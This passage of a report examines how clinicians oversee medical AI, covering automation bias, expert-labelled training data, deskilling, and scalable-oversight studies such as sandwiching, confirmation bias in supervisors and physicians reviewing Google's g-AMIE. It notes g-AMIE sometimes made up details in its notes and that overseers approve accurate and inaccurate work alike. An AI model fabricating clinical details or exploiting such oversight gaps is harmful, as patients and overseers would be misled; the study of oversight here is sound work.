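| AI alone | 0.824 | 0.774–0.874 |
| AI given the radiologist's opinion | 0.841 | 0.791–0.891 |

The radiologists improved with the AI's help but remained about eight percentage points behind the AI alone. Some of their improvement may have come from practice, because they always read the scans without AI first and saw the same scans again within a week.

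The system used a fixed calculation to combine each radiologist's opinion with the AI's prediction. The radiologist had answered yes or no without seeing the AI's prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The system blended in the radiologist's answer only when the AI's own probability was near 0.5. Ruffle and colleagues used some of the readings to tune how uncertain the AI had to be and how much weight, between 0.1 and 0.8, the radiologist's answer received. They then tested these settings on other readings.

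Suppose the AI gives a 55% chance that the tumour will light up, and the radiologist gives a fairly confident "no", which counts as 20%. If the radiologist's weight is 0.3, the combined figure is 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 20%, or 44.5%, and the answer changes from yes to no. In the study, the radiologists' opinions helped mostly by reducing false alarms. The AI's specificity rose from 72.7% to 77.9%, while its sensitivity fell from 92% to 91%.

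The improvement from 0.824 to 0.841 is less than two extra correct answers per 100 scans, and the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. Overlap doesn't rule out a real gain when both versions judge the same scans, but the evidence for one is weak. (The AI's intervals all extend exactly 0.05 either side of the result, which suggests that they are only approximate.)

The published confidence scores are also puzzling, because every wrong answer the AI gave on its own had a score of 10 out of 10. Consulting the radiologist only when that score was low would never have corrected those answers. The actual rule for consulting presumably used the AI's underlying probabilities, which may have indicated more uncertainty.

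None of the 11 radiologists was a top expert on this task. The best had an AUC of 0.873, compared with 0.908 for the AI. If the small gain is real, people who are less accurate than an AI can still improve its decisions, as probability theory predicts when they and the AI make different errors. A top expert's opinion would presumably deserve more weight, and the same method could be used to estimate how much from her past readings.

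Asking for the radiologist's opinion before showing the AI's is essential. After radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their agreement with one another rose from 0.33 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that increase comes from improved accuracy, but radiologists who see the same prediction may also repeat its mistakes, which makes their opinions less useful for catching the AI's errors.

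### Comparing the remedies

Researchers have also tried to help clinicians weigh the advice better themselves. The measured effects vary widely, as do the reasons to doubt them.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician gives a verdict before seeing the AI's | Wrong advice swayed 33.9% of readings, compared with 36.1% when it came first | The two rates count slightly different mistakes |
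| Heatmaps show which areas influenced the AI | The same rates fell to 17.2% and 17.8% | The heatmap session came last |
| AI marks its own uncertain cases | Sensitivity of 93% or 95%, compared with 73.3% with standard AI | Needs larger reader studies |

The first two rows come from the Milan experiment, where recording a verdict first made almost no difference. It also didn't eliminate automation neglect among the radiologists in Agarwal's third design, who had read every X-ray before seeing the AI's predictions. But nobody can measure who was right in a disagreement without a record of what the human thought beforehand. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends recording a verdict first and advises doctors to write a line each time they and the AI disagree, so that after a year they can see where the tool fails in their own department.

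The heatmaps had a much larger effect, but that effect may not carry over to real errors. The researchers altered the AI's recommendations, while the heatmaps presumably still reflected its original assessment, so a mismatch between the two could have exposed the false advice. When the AI itself makes a mistake, the heatmap is likely to support it. Pesapane also warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

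Explanations may help non-specialists most. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment led by Susanne Gaube of Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. The internal medicine and emergency doctors in the experiment read chest X-rays significantly better after seeing annotated AI advice, while the radiologists improved only slightly.

Marking uncertain cases looks more promising. Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues tested a system that sorts its assessments into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, and suggests that radiologists rely on their own judgment for the uncertain ones. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports the sensitivities in the table and a sensitivity of 61.7% for unaided reading. Specificity didn't differ significantly.

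Agarwal's results suggest why this might work. The radiologists in that study saw the AI's probabilities, and the uncertain ones made them less accurate. Telling a radiologist to disregard the AI on cases where it is uncertain is close to having her read them without it. This won't help with errors the AI makes confidently, which are common in some of the chatbots tested on hard radiology cases.

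None of these experiments measured the effect of feedback on outcomes, the obvious remedy for people who don't know when to trust an AI. Ordinary experience isn't a substitute for such feedback. In the lung-clot study, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues couldn't tell whether radiologists who rejected fewer flags over time had learned anything. Martin found that well-calibrated radiologists gained more from AI, which is some reason to expect that telling people how often they are right would help. A hospital could test this by giving half of its radiologists monthly results for a random sample of disagreements, including flags they had rejected, and comparing the two groups' accuracy on new cases.

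### Blame and the last word

Paying radiologists to be accurate doesn't seem to be enough, because they still have to know when the AI is right. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists, chosen at random, a chance to win a $120 bonus that depended on how close their probabilities were to the right answers. The incentive didn't significantly change the effect of the AI's advice.

Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that people who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. Legal accountability, however, may make doctors more likely to defer to AI. In 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published a mock-jury experiment in *NEJM AI* with more than 1,300 American adults, who read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with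 the patient if an AI had detected the bleed, compared with about 56% if there had been no AI and 50% if the AI had also missed it.

Jurors in such cases see only the times when overruling the AI turned out badly. The London arbiters overruled it correctly for 2,307 healthy women and wrongly for 93 women with cancer, but only the 93 would have had a reason to sue. A top expert who knows this may accept flags she believes are false, and her patients would then lose some of the benefit of her better judgment. In the brain-bleed case, jurors were more lenient if they learned how often the AI raised false alarms, so hospitals have a reason to keep good records of its errors.

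Agarwal and colleagues considered whether fear of liability could explain their results, for instance if radiologists raised their estimates when the AI rated a finding as likely but never lowered them when it rated one as unlikely. Radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI rated a finding as very unlikely. But the X-rays came from old cases and nobody could be sued over them, so the same radiologists might behave more defensively at work.

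Current rules mostly leave the final decision to a clinician. Agarwal and colleagues note that AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration for clinical decisions usually support doctors rather than act alone. EDITH's two-person rule for final decisions has the same effect.

These rules don't allow the arrangements that did best in the two main experiments. Agarwal and colleagues would let the AI decide some cases alone, and Ruffle and colleagues got their highest accuracy when the AI made the final decision after receiving a radiologist's opinion. A hospital could still calculate the combined verdict and show it to the radiologist as advice. But she might give it too little weight, or count her own opinion twice because the verdict already includes it.

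## How top experts' judgments are used to train medical AI

When an expert overrules an AI, she changes one patient's care, but if developers use her correction to train the next version, it can affect every patient the system is used for from then on.

An image-reading system learns from labelled examples. Its developers show it an image, adjust it slightly to bring its answer closer to the label, and repeat this millions of times. That takes far more labels than top experts could supply, so developers tend to get most of their labels from ordinary graders. They save the experts for a small set of cases, which they use to compare versions of the system and test the final one.

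### Adjudicated labels for diabetic eye disease

At Google, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, divided the work this way for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Graders judge it from photographs on a five-step scale, from no disease to the most severe form. The researchers trained their system on about 1.67 million photographs with grades from a screening network's staff and from ophthalmologists. For another 3,737 photographs, used to tune the system, and 1,958 used to test it, they turned to specialists in the retina:

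1. Three specialists graded every photograph independently.
2. They went back to each photograph on which they had not all agreed, partly in their own time and partly in live sessions.
3. They discussed it until all three accepted the same grade, which became the adjudicated label.

Through discussion, the three specialists found cases that a majority vote would have missed. The final labels put 210 test photographs at moderate disease or worse. Individually, the specialists had caught between 74% and 82% of these, and a majority vote would have caught 88%. The vote would have missed 25 and labeled 22 of those as showing no disease.

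Working alone, two of the three specialists were no more sensitive than the three general ophthalmologists who graded the same photographs, although they raised slightly fewer false alarms. So the quality of the labels came mostly from the specialists' discussion and less from their credentials. The specialists never discussed a mistake that all three had made independently, and it stayed in the labels.

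The tuning set is only 0.22% of the size of the training set, but developers use it to choose settings that training can't determine, such as how sharp the input images should be. They train several versions of the system and keep whichever does best on the tuning set, so errors in its labels can lead them to keep the wrong version.

Image sharpness shows how this can happen. The earliest sign of the disease is often a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, which may fill less than one pixel of a small image but about seven pixels of the larger images that Krause and colleagues adopted. Larger images improved the detection of mild or worse disease by only about 1% when measured against the specialists' majority vote, but raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the adjudicated labels. The majority had graded 58 of the 125 mild cases in the test set as healthy, so detecting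 those cases did not improve a system's score under the majority's labels.

The system was about as accurate as the individual ophthalmologists and retina specialists, even though most of its training labels came from people with less training than the specialists. This is possible because inconsistent mistakes partly cancel out across a million images. If graders miss a sign a third of the time, the system can still learn to report it. But when most graders make the same mistake, it doesn't cancel out. Marks such as dust spots on the lens, which can look like disease, accounted for 39 of the 193 disagreements between the ophthalmologists' majority and the adjudicated labels.

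Krause and colleagues credit the adjudicated tuning set with much of the system's improvement over Google's earlier one. But they also added training images and changed the system's design, and did not compare two systems that differed only in their tuning labels. They published their adjudicated grades for one public image collection, so other teams could test systems against them.

### How ordinary labels hide a better model

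Suppose an ordinary specialist labels 1,000 scans as diseased or healthy and gets 120 wrong. A colleague also gets 120 wrong, and 80 of these are the same scans, because the same faint signs mislead both. A model gets 50 wrong, including 20 that the specialist mislabeled.

| | True accuracy | Accuracy measured against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 88% | 92% |
| Model | 95% | 87% |

The colleague differs from the labels on 80 scans. On 40 of these only the colleague is wrong, and on the other 40 only the label is wrong. The model differs from the labels on 130 scans, and the label is wrong on 100 of them. Even a perfect model would score 88%, which is below the colleague's score. A hospital that trusted these scores would let the colleague overrule a model that makes fewer than half as many mistakes.

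Top experts can correct this without reading all 1,000 scans. They can skip the scans where the model and the label agree, because both are right or both are wrong, which doesn't help show which is better. If the experts are always right, they will side with the model in 100 of the 130 disputes, where the model and the label disagree. Reviewing 30 disputes at random would usually be enough to show that the model is better, because the experts would side with it in about 23 of them. Finding 30 disputes would take about 230 labelled scans.

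A smaller lead takes much more work to detect. If the model were right on 90% of the scans and shared 40 mistakes with the labels, the experts would have to settle about 380 disputes from around 2,700 scans.

Relabelling only the disputed scans creates the opposite error. In the first example, the experts would fix 100 wrong labels but never see the 20 scans that the model and the label both got wrong. The model would score 97% against the corrected labels, two points too high. To detect this, the experts also need to read a random sample of the agreed scans. About one in 43 agreed scans would have a wrong label, so a sample of 200 should include four or five.

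### Turning corrections into written rules

A corrected label shows that an answer was wrong, but not why. In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) collected experts' reasons as well. Their system, liteOdyssey, diagnoses rare genetic diseases by having a general-purpose language model follow a long written procedure, which they call a policy. They developed it on 50 published cases:

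1. Clinicians wrote down how they approach such a case, as the first version of the policy.
2. GPT-5.4 followed the policy on all 50 cases without knowing the diagnoses.
3. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, used a marking scheme designed by experts to find the step where the reasoning had gone wrong, and proposed a change to the policy.
4. A clinical expert accepted the change only if it was sound medicine, not a trick that suited the test cases, and only if results on the 50 cases got no worse.

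The process took 42 rounds, 17 of which led to a change. Nguyen and colleagues refer to "a clinical expert" in one place and "clinicians" in another, so the policy may reflect the judgment of very few people.

Some of the rules limit when the model can rely on intuition. When database evidence clearly favours one disease, the model must not demote it because the patient's overall picture "feels" like an unrelated syndrome. But if the remaining candidates are closely related, the model should choose the disease that best fits the whole patient, even if another scores slightly higher.

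On 1,243 public cases, liteOdyssey ranked the correct disease first 59.3% of the time, compared with 26.5% for GPT-5.4 alone. The figures were almost the same for the 679 diseases not used in development (59.0% and 25.9%), which is good evidence that the policy generalizes beyond the 50 cases.

But GPT-5.4 alone had no access to medical databases, and liteOdyssey did. Nguyen and colleagues separated the two effects on most of the cases, using a slightly stricter way of marking. Combining their three groups of cases gives these results:

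| Version of GPT-5.4 | Correct disease ranked first (1,093 cases) |
|---|---|
| Patient's features only | 18% |
| Improved instructions and access to databases | 45% |
| Full policy with purpose-built tools | 57% |

The policy and its tools therefore account for about 12 of the 39 percentage points gained. The experts also deserve some credit for the rest, because the same process led to the choice of databases. Another reason for caution is that the public cases come from published reports and the system can search the medical literature, so it may sometimes have found the report that described the patient.

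The gain was much smaller among patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people whom ordinary specialists could not diagnose. After adapting the policy to 50 of them, Nguyen and colleagues tested it on the other 465. It ranked the right disease first for 89 patients, compared with 72 for the model alone. Physicians who didn't know which version had produced each answer also rated the full system higher, so the improvement is probably real. AI was still well behind the best human teams on these cases, because the network had diagnosed all of these patients, though presumably often with evidence the system didn't have.

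The policy has a practical advantage over labels because it still works when the model changes. With the same text, a much smaller open model reached 57.2% on the larger public collection, close to GPT-5.4's 59.6%, but the small model did considerably worse on the other collection.

### When doctors stop improving the answers

OpenAI has tested whether doctors can still correct its models. Its HealthBench test, released in May 2025, has 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped write the conversations and about 48,000 marking criteria, which GPT-4.1 applies automatically.

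OpenAI asked doctors to write replies either alone or by improving a model's replies. Louie gives approximate scores in *AI Passes Physician-Level Responses in OpenAI's HealthBench*. Doctors alone scored 0.13. Replies from September 2024 models scored 0.28, and doctors who started from those replies raised the score to 0.31. Replies from April 2025 models scored between 0.48 and 0.49, whether or not a doctor had worked on them.

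A score of 0.13 is weak evidence of how much doctors know. OpenAI noted that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies. The marking also rewards completeness, whereas doctors tend to shorten drafts. In *Editing with AI* (2025), a separate study of replies to patients, doctors cut the AI's drafts from an average of 356 characters to 264. If the HealthBench doctors did the same, they may have deleted points that the marking scheme rewarded. A later version of the test, HealthBench Professional, adjusts its scores for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

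On that version, doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The test deliberately over-represents conversations that are difficult for models, which makes their lead more impressive. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reported that a panel of physicians had rated replies by GPT-5.5 Instant above replies by other physicians. But in both comparisons the doctors wrote their own replies, so neither shows whether doctors could improve on the newer models' replies. OpenAI also ran all of these tests on its own products.

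The closest study to an independent replication is *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), which tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients and drafts notes for a physician to approve. In its simulated consultations, physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit the notes 40% of the time. An independent panel compared the notes before and after editing and found no significant improvement in the quality of care.

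Doctors' edits can include useful corrections even when they don't improve an AI's answers on average. Suppose 60 of 1,000 AI answers contain an error and doctors edit 100 answers. They fix 30 errors, introduce 30 new ones and make 40 changes of style, so the total number of errors stays the same. But if a panel checked the 100 edits and the developers trained only on the 30 real fixes, the next version might avoid half of the original errors.

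Checking the edits is slow. In *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of edits to hospital summaries, nurse practitioners spent 22.5 hours on 75 judgments, or 18 minutes each. At that speed, three judges would need a combined 90 hours to check the 100 edits, or three hours for every real fix. Developers could save much of that time by finding the doctors whose edits help most. HealthBench's published averages don't show whether a few doctors were still improving the April 2025 models' replies while others made them worse.

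In an August 2026 *JAMA* article, reported by Medical Economics, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, including the technology investor Vinod Khosla, take a more pessimistic view. They argue that when AI is consistently better than people, having people correct it probably makes it worse. This fits the 2024 meta-analysis of human–AI experiments, in which combinations did worse than the AI alone whenever the AI was better than the people. But their argument is about care, where a bad correction reaches the patient, whereas developers can discard bad corrections before training a model on them.

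Experts who can't write a better answer may still be able to say what a good one must contain. OpenAI says physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, and that it turns their comments into marking criteria. Software then applies the criteria for far less than expert review, which costs $5 to $10 per answer according to *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*. Experts also need to check the software. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, two physicians marked 197 answers, a third settled their differences, and HealthBench's automatic marker matched the result on 189. But as with expert panels, a model gets no credit for a correct point that no expert listed.

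### Labels that echo the AI

The cheapest expert labels come from doctors' daily work, but the doctors have usually seen the AI's answer before giving their own. In the earlier example, an expert is right on 92% of scans and an AI is right on 90%, with independent errors. Suppose that seeing the AI's answer leads her to adopt it in half of the cases where they disagree.

| Per 1,000 scans | She labels before seeing the AI's answer | She labels after seeing it |
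|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 920 | 910 |
| AI errors that her labels correct | 92 | 46 |
| AI's measured accuracy | 83.6% | 91.8% |

Her labels are almost as accurate as before, so checking their quality would reveal few problems. But they contain half as many corrections for the AI to learn from, and they make the AI look eight points better although it has not changed. If the developers retrain on these labels and repeat the process, the errors she accepted become harder to remove each time.

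The doctors in *Editing with AI* mostly made minimal changes to the AI's drafts, and their answers became more alike. Asking experts to record their own verdict before seeing the AI's, even for only a random tenth of cases, would prevent the problem in the table. It won't help with labels taken from routine outcomes, which suffer from verification bias. When arbiters dismiss a case the AI flagged, the patient often gets no further tests, so a missed cancer can be labeled as healthy. An AI that learns from those labels would stop flagging the cancers that arbiters tend to dismiss.

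### One expert's habits

Experts also disagree about rules, and a model can apply one expert's rule to everyone it screens. In the study by Krause and colleagues, some retina specialists referred patients for possible swelling of the central retina if fatty deposits lay within two disc diameters of its centre (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye). The standard protocol set the limit at one. The specialists agreed to use one for the test photographs, but the tuning photographs had been graded using two.

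This may have affected the system, which wrongly flagged 97 of 1,734 test photographs for this condition. Its specificity was 94.4%, compared with about 99% for the ophthalmologists. The researchers had also set the system to favour sensitivity, which could explain most of the difference. A system tuned to the wider rule could over-refer patients in every clinic that installed it, whereas a doctor who used the rule would over-refer only some of their own patients.

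Recording who supplied each label makes such habits easier to find. Krause and colleagues trained their system to predict the screening network's grades and the ophthalmologists' grades separately, so it didn't have to blend two ways of grading. With liteOdyssey, clinicians can read the rules and change any they disagree with. *Actionable Feedback* separates edits that the patient's record supports from edits that reflect one person's preferences, but it uses simulated edits and has yet to show that the distinction holds for real ones.

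### Updating a system already in use

Even a well-checked correction may take a long time to reach patients. In the United States, a company that significantly changes an AI device usually needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration. A 2022 law allows a faster process, in which the company and the agency agree in advance on what the company may change and how it will test each new version.

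Such rules make sense because a change that fixes one error can cause another. GPT-5.4 alone correctly diagnosed a patient with Nijmegen breakage syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. With the policy, it preferred a disease that looks almost the same. Requiring that results on the 50 development cases get no worse could not rule out mistakes on other cases.

Reusing one test set for every update is risky. If a company tries 40 small changes on the same 1,000 adjudicated scans and keeps those that raise the score, some will have raised it only by luck. Each important update should therefore be tested on some newly adjudicated cases, so frequent updates need a steady supply of expert time. A hospital could at least give its doctors a list of the errors that experts have already found in the current version.

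### Will there still be top experts?

Training medical AI on experts' judgments depends on people who can judge cases well without the AI. The best-known evidence that they may be losing that ability is a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, which measured how often doctors found adenomas (precancerous growths) during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced it. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found them in about 39 more patients.

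Chance is an unlikely explanation, although the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. A larger problem is that the study had no comparison group of centres without AI. The two periods fell in different seasons, and their patients may have differed, partly because the later group included only those whom doctors still examined without AI once it was available. The fall remained after a statistical adjustment for known differences, but this adjustment can't remove unknown ones.

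The study also doesn't show that the doctors had lost any skill. People who are used to having software check the screen may search less carefully when the software is off, and they might recover within days if they knew it would stay off. This matters for training AI because an expert who labels scans for a tuning set knows that no software will catch her mistakes. Testing the same doctors again after a month without AI would help distinguish a careless habit from a lasting loss of skill.

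*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes a prospective trial that measures how often doctors with different levels of experience find a polyp of at least 5 mm. It also notes that there is still little evidence on whether AI improves or erodes doctors' skills over time.

AI might even help trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), another Polish study, found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had learned without it. Having the system point out each polyp may have helped them learn. But the study covered only six doctors, so one or two talented people could have produced the result. And in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the least experienced readers were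 the most swayed by wrong advice, which suggests that trainees also need practice without AI.

Even a small loss of skill could leave far fewer top experts, because they are at the upper end of the range. Suppose specialists' accuracy averages 85%, with about two thirds of them between 82% and 88%, and the AI is right 88% of the time. About 16 in 100 specialists would outperform the AI and count as top experts. If every specialist became one percentage point less accurate, only about nine would. If the AI also improved to 91%, only about one would.

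Regular sessions without AI would help preserve these skills, show whether they are declining, and produce labels that the AI hasn't influenced. In mammography this adds little risk for patients, because the AI can read the same images afterwards and flag what the doctor missed. But a colonoscopy is over once the doctor withdraws the camera. Trials suggest that AI helps doctors find adenomas, though some studies of everyday practice have questioned this. If it does help, patients examined without it would be more likely to leave with an adenoma still in place.

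## What the medical evidence suggests for overseeing AI that exceeds every expert

If AI keeps improving, or specialists lose some of their skill, no expert will outperform AI on some medical tasks. People who are less accurate than the AI will still have to check its work. Methods for doing this are called scalable oversight. Researchers mostly study them with general-purpose AI in mind, such as a system that writes more code than people can read. These methods are hard to test in advance because once an AI is better than everyone, nobody may be able to tell whether the supervision worked.

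### An AI between two groups of people

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) described a way to practise overseeing AI before it exceeds every expert. The method, called sandwiching and based on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, uses an AI that is more able than one group of people but less able than a group of experts. The less able group supervises the AI without help from the experts, who only check at the end how well the supervisors did. Cotra asked, as an example, whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature.

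Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version with multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. Participants answered 57% correctly on their own. The chatbot also got 57% when asked directly, and 66% with the best prompting. Participants who could question the chatbot freely reached 75%, still well below the 90% estimated for experts. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which real supervisors would not.

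Five people took this test and another five took a reading test. In each group, one person working without help scored higher than the chatbot (84% and 89%). Bowman and colleagues left both out of the results because sandwiching needs supervisors who are less able than the AI. Their counterparts in a hospital would be the top experts.

Medical AI that is better than most specialists but worse than a few fits this design well. Ordinary specialists can supervise it, and top experts can check how well they do it. In the original design, the experts' judgment is the highest standard available, but in medicine a biopsy or a later diagnosis can show that the top experts were wrong too. Researchers could therefore use old mammograms with several years of follow-up to test how well people supervise an AI that is more accurate than every radiologist.

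The London study, in which arbiters dismissed 93 women with cancer whom the AI had flagged, came close to such a test. But it did not compare the arbiters' own accuracy with the AI's, and it tested only one way of supervising the AI.

### Judging the AI or copying it

The participants could have scored 75% with the chatbot's help without ever noticing that it was wrong, which is a simpler explanation than good supervision. Suppose they knew the answers to 43% of the questions. Guessing among four options on the rest would give them 57%, which is what they scored alone. Copying the chatbot on the rest would give them about 76%, almost exactly what they scored with its help.

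In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and found some support for this explanation. On the exam questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this isn't conclusive. But if copying explains the gain, it will shrink as AI improves, because supervisors will know fewer things that the AI doesn't.

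In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that most people would know little about. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The chatbot's initial answers were right on three of each person's four questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. They scored 55% alone and 71% after questioning the chatbot. They would have scored 75% if they had copied its initial answers.

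According to the published figures, participants gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot had got wrong, but the wrong answer to about 100 of the 576 that it had got right, which is how they lost those four points. Twenty of the 72 were not really successes of supervision, because the chatbot had switched to the right answer and argued for it during the conversation.

Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both options. Overall, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Those who read the arguments did better than the others when the chatbot was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison.

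The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They scored 74%, or 73% when GPT-4 also gave them a list of things to look up. GPT-4 alone scored 75%. The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

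Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied at least twice as much. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much, but we would expect this pattern if seeing the AI's answer first pulls everyone's accuracy towards the AI's, which helps weak supervisors but holds back the best.

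A test with mammograms could separate these effects. Researchers would give several groups of ordinary readers the same disputed cases. One group would see the AI's marks, another would record a verdict before seeing them, and a third would read the AI's arguments for and against each mark. Follow-up would show which group made the fewest mistakes. Top experts could then read the same images to show how many of the remaining mistakes a better reader would have avoided.

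### Physicians overseeing AMIE

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* also compared how well physicians supervised g-AMIE, Google's patient-interviewing system, with how well they supervised people. Actors played patients in 60 scripted scenarios. g-AMIE was not allowed to give a diagnosis or next steps during the interview, but it wrote notes and drafted a message to each patient that included both. A group of 20 early-career primary care doctors did the same job under the same rules, as did a group of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants.

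Another 20 primary care doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the results without knowing whether a person or the AI had done the interview. They could edit everything, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

| Who did the interview | Right diagnosis ranked first | Messages the overseers accepted | Scenarios where edits improved the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
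| g-AMIE | 82% | 93% | 7% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63% | 93% | 17% |
| Early-career doctors | 53% | 80% | 20% |

The overseers accepted the same share of messages from g-AMIE as from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, although g-AMIE's diagnoses were right much more often. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence that the work is accurate. The overseers' edits helped most when the interviewer was least accurate. With g-AMIE, their edits improved the diagnosis in four scenarios and made it worse in 13.

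The overseers also let some mistakes through. g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was wrong in 11 scenarios, but the overseers held back only four messages, so at least seven went out in scenarios with a wrong leading diagnosis, unless an edit had corrected it. Some of these messages may still have been sensible, because a message can recommend a test that would reveal the right disease. But independent physicians approved of the overseers' decisions in only half of the scenarios, and their most common complaint was that the overseers had not edited the notes appropriately.

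Oversight was difficult partly because the overseers couldn't question the patient. On average, g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs on each scenario's checklist, more than either group of clinicians, but an overseer reading the transcript could easily miss a symptom that nobody had asked about. Overseers were better at catching mistakes they could check against the transcript, and consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or got wrong. That suggests giving supervisors of AI as many claims as possible that they can check against a record, and relying less on their overall impression of whether the answer is right.

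The result is partly encouraging for supervision. Reviewing a case took about 60% of the time of a full text consultation, and g-AMIE with an overseer did better than either group of clinicians with an overseer. Some of the harmful edits may also reflect different priorities, since the overseers sometimes edited with billing or later care in mind. But without the scripts, no one could have known that the edits did more harm than good to the diagnoses. A clinic with only its own records would have seen that doctors approved 93% of the messages.

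### What 100 checked prescriptions can prove

Utah is relaxing physicians' supervision of an AI in stages. A pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

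Suppose the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions. If the true error rate were 3%, the chance of this happening would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 100 prescriptions therefore rule out error rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, finding no errors in n cases rules out rates above roughly 3/n at the same confidence level.

This assumes that the physician notices every error. One who notices only half would need twice as many clean checks to rule out the same rate:

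| Prescriptions checked without finding a serious error | Highest plausible error rate if the physician notices every error | If the physician notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The experiments on automation bias and g-AMIE are a reason to take the last column seriously, since a physician who sees the AI's choice first may accept it too readily. The pilot could measure this by including a few deliberately wrong prescriptions in the first 100 and counting how many the physician catches. The software would stop any the physician missed from reaching a patient.

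The AI's errors may also be concentrated in one kind of patient, such as pregnant women, for whom some acne creams are unsuitable. If such patients made up 1% of the total and the AI always got them wrong, there would be a 37% chance that none of them was among the first 100 patients. By the 500th patient, that chance would fall below 1%, so the second stage is valuable even though the physician can no longer stop a mistake in advance.

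The weekly sample is mainly useful for detecting a decline, for instance after a software update. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate from 0.5% to 3%. Each week's sample would have slightly less than an even chance of containing any errors, so it could take months to be sure that the rate had changed. That delay is probably acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do lasting harm. For drugs that can kill, a state would need far more checks before relaxing supervision.

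### Experts who can only rule answers out

One physician can judge every acne prescription, but no doctor knows every field well enough to judge an AI that diagnoses any disease. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from such judgments alone.

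Each case has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. For each case, the organisers choose one of the specialists at random and ask only whether the answer is in that person's field. If the specialist says no, that option is ruled out. The organisers then count how often the AI had picked the option that the specialist ruled out. If this share is q:

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × q

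The formula works because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones. With four options, each wrong answer from the AI has a one in three chance of being the one ruled out. If the AI picked the ruled-out option in 10% of cases, it was wrong in about 30%, so its accuracy is about 70%.

Measuring accuracy with rule-outs takes more judgments. In this example, about 390 rule-outs give the same precision as 100 complete answers. With 16 options and an AI that is right only 20% of the time, about 7,100 rule-outs are needed.

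Yin and colleagues tested the formula on standard exams with known answers. On medical licensing questions, three runs of 300 rule-outs each estimated the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano at 92.67% on average, compared with 92.66% on the full set of answers. The match was this close partly by luck, because a single run had a standard error of nearly three percentage points. On a harder general exam, the average estimate was also close (77% against 78%), but the three runs varied widely. Adding some complete answers made the estimates steadier.

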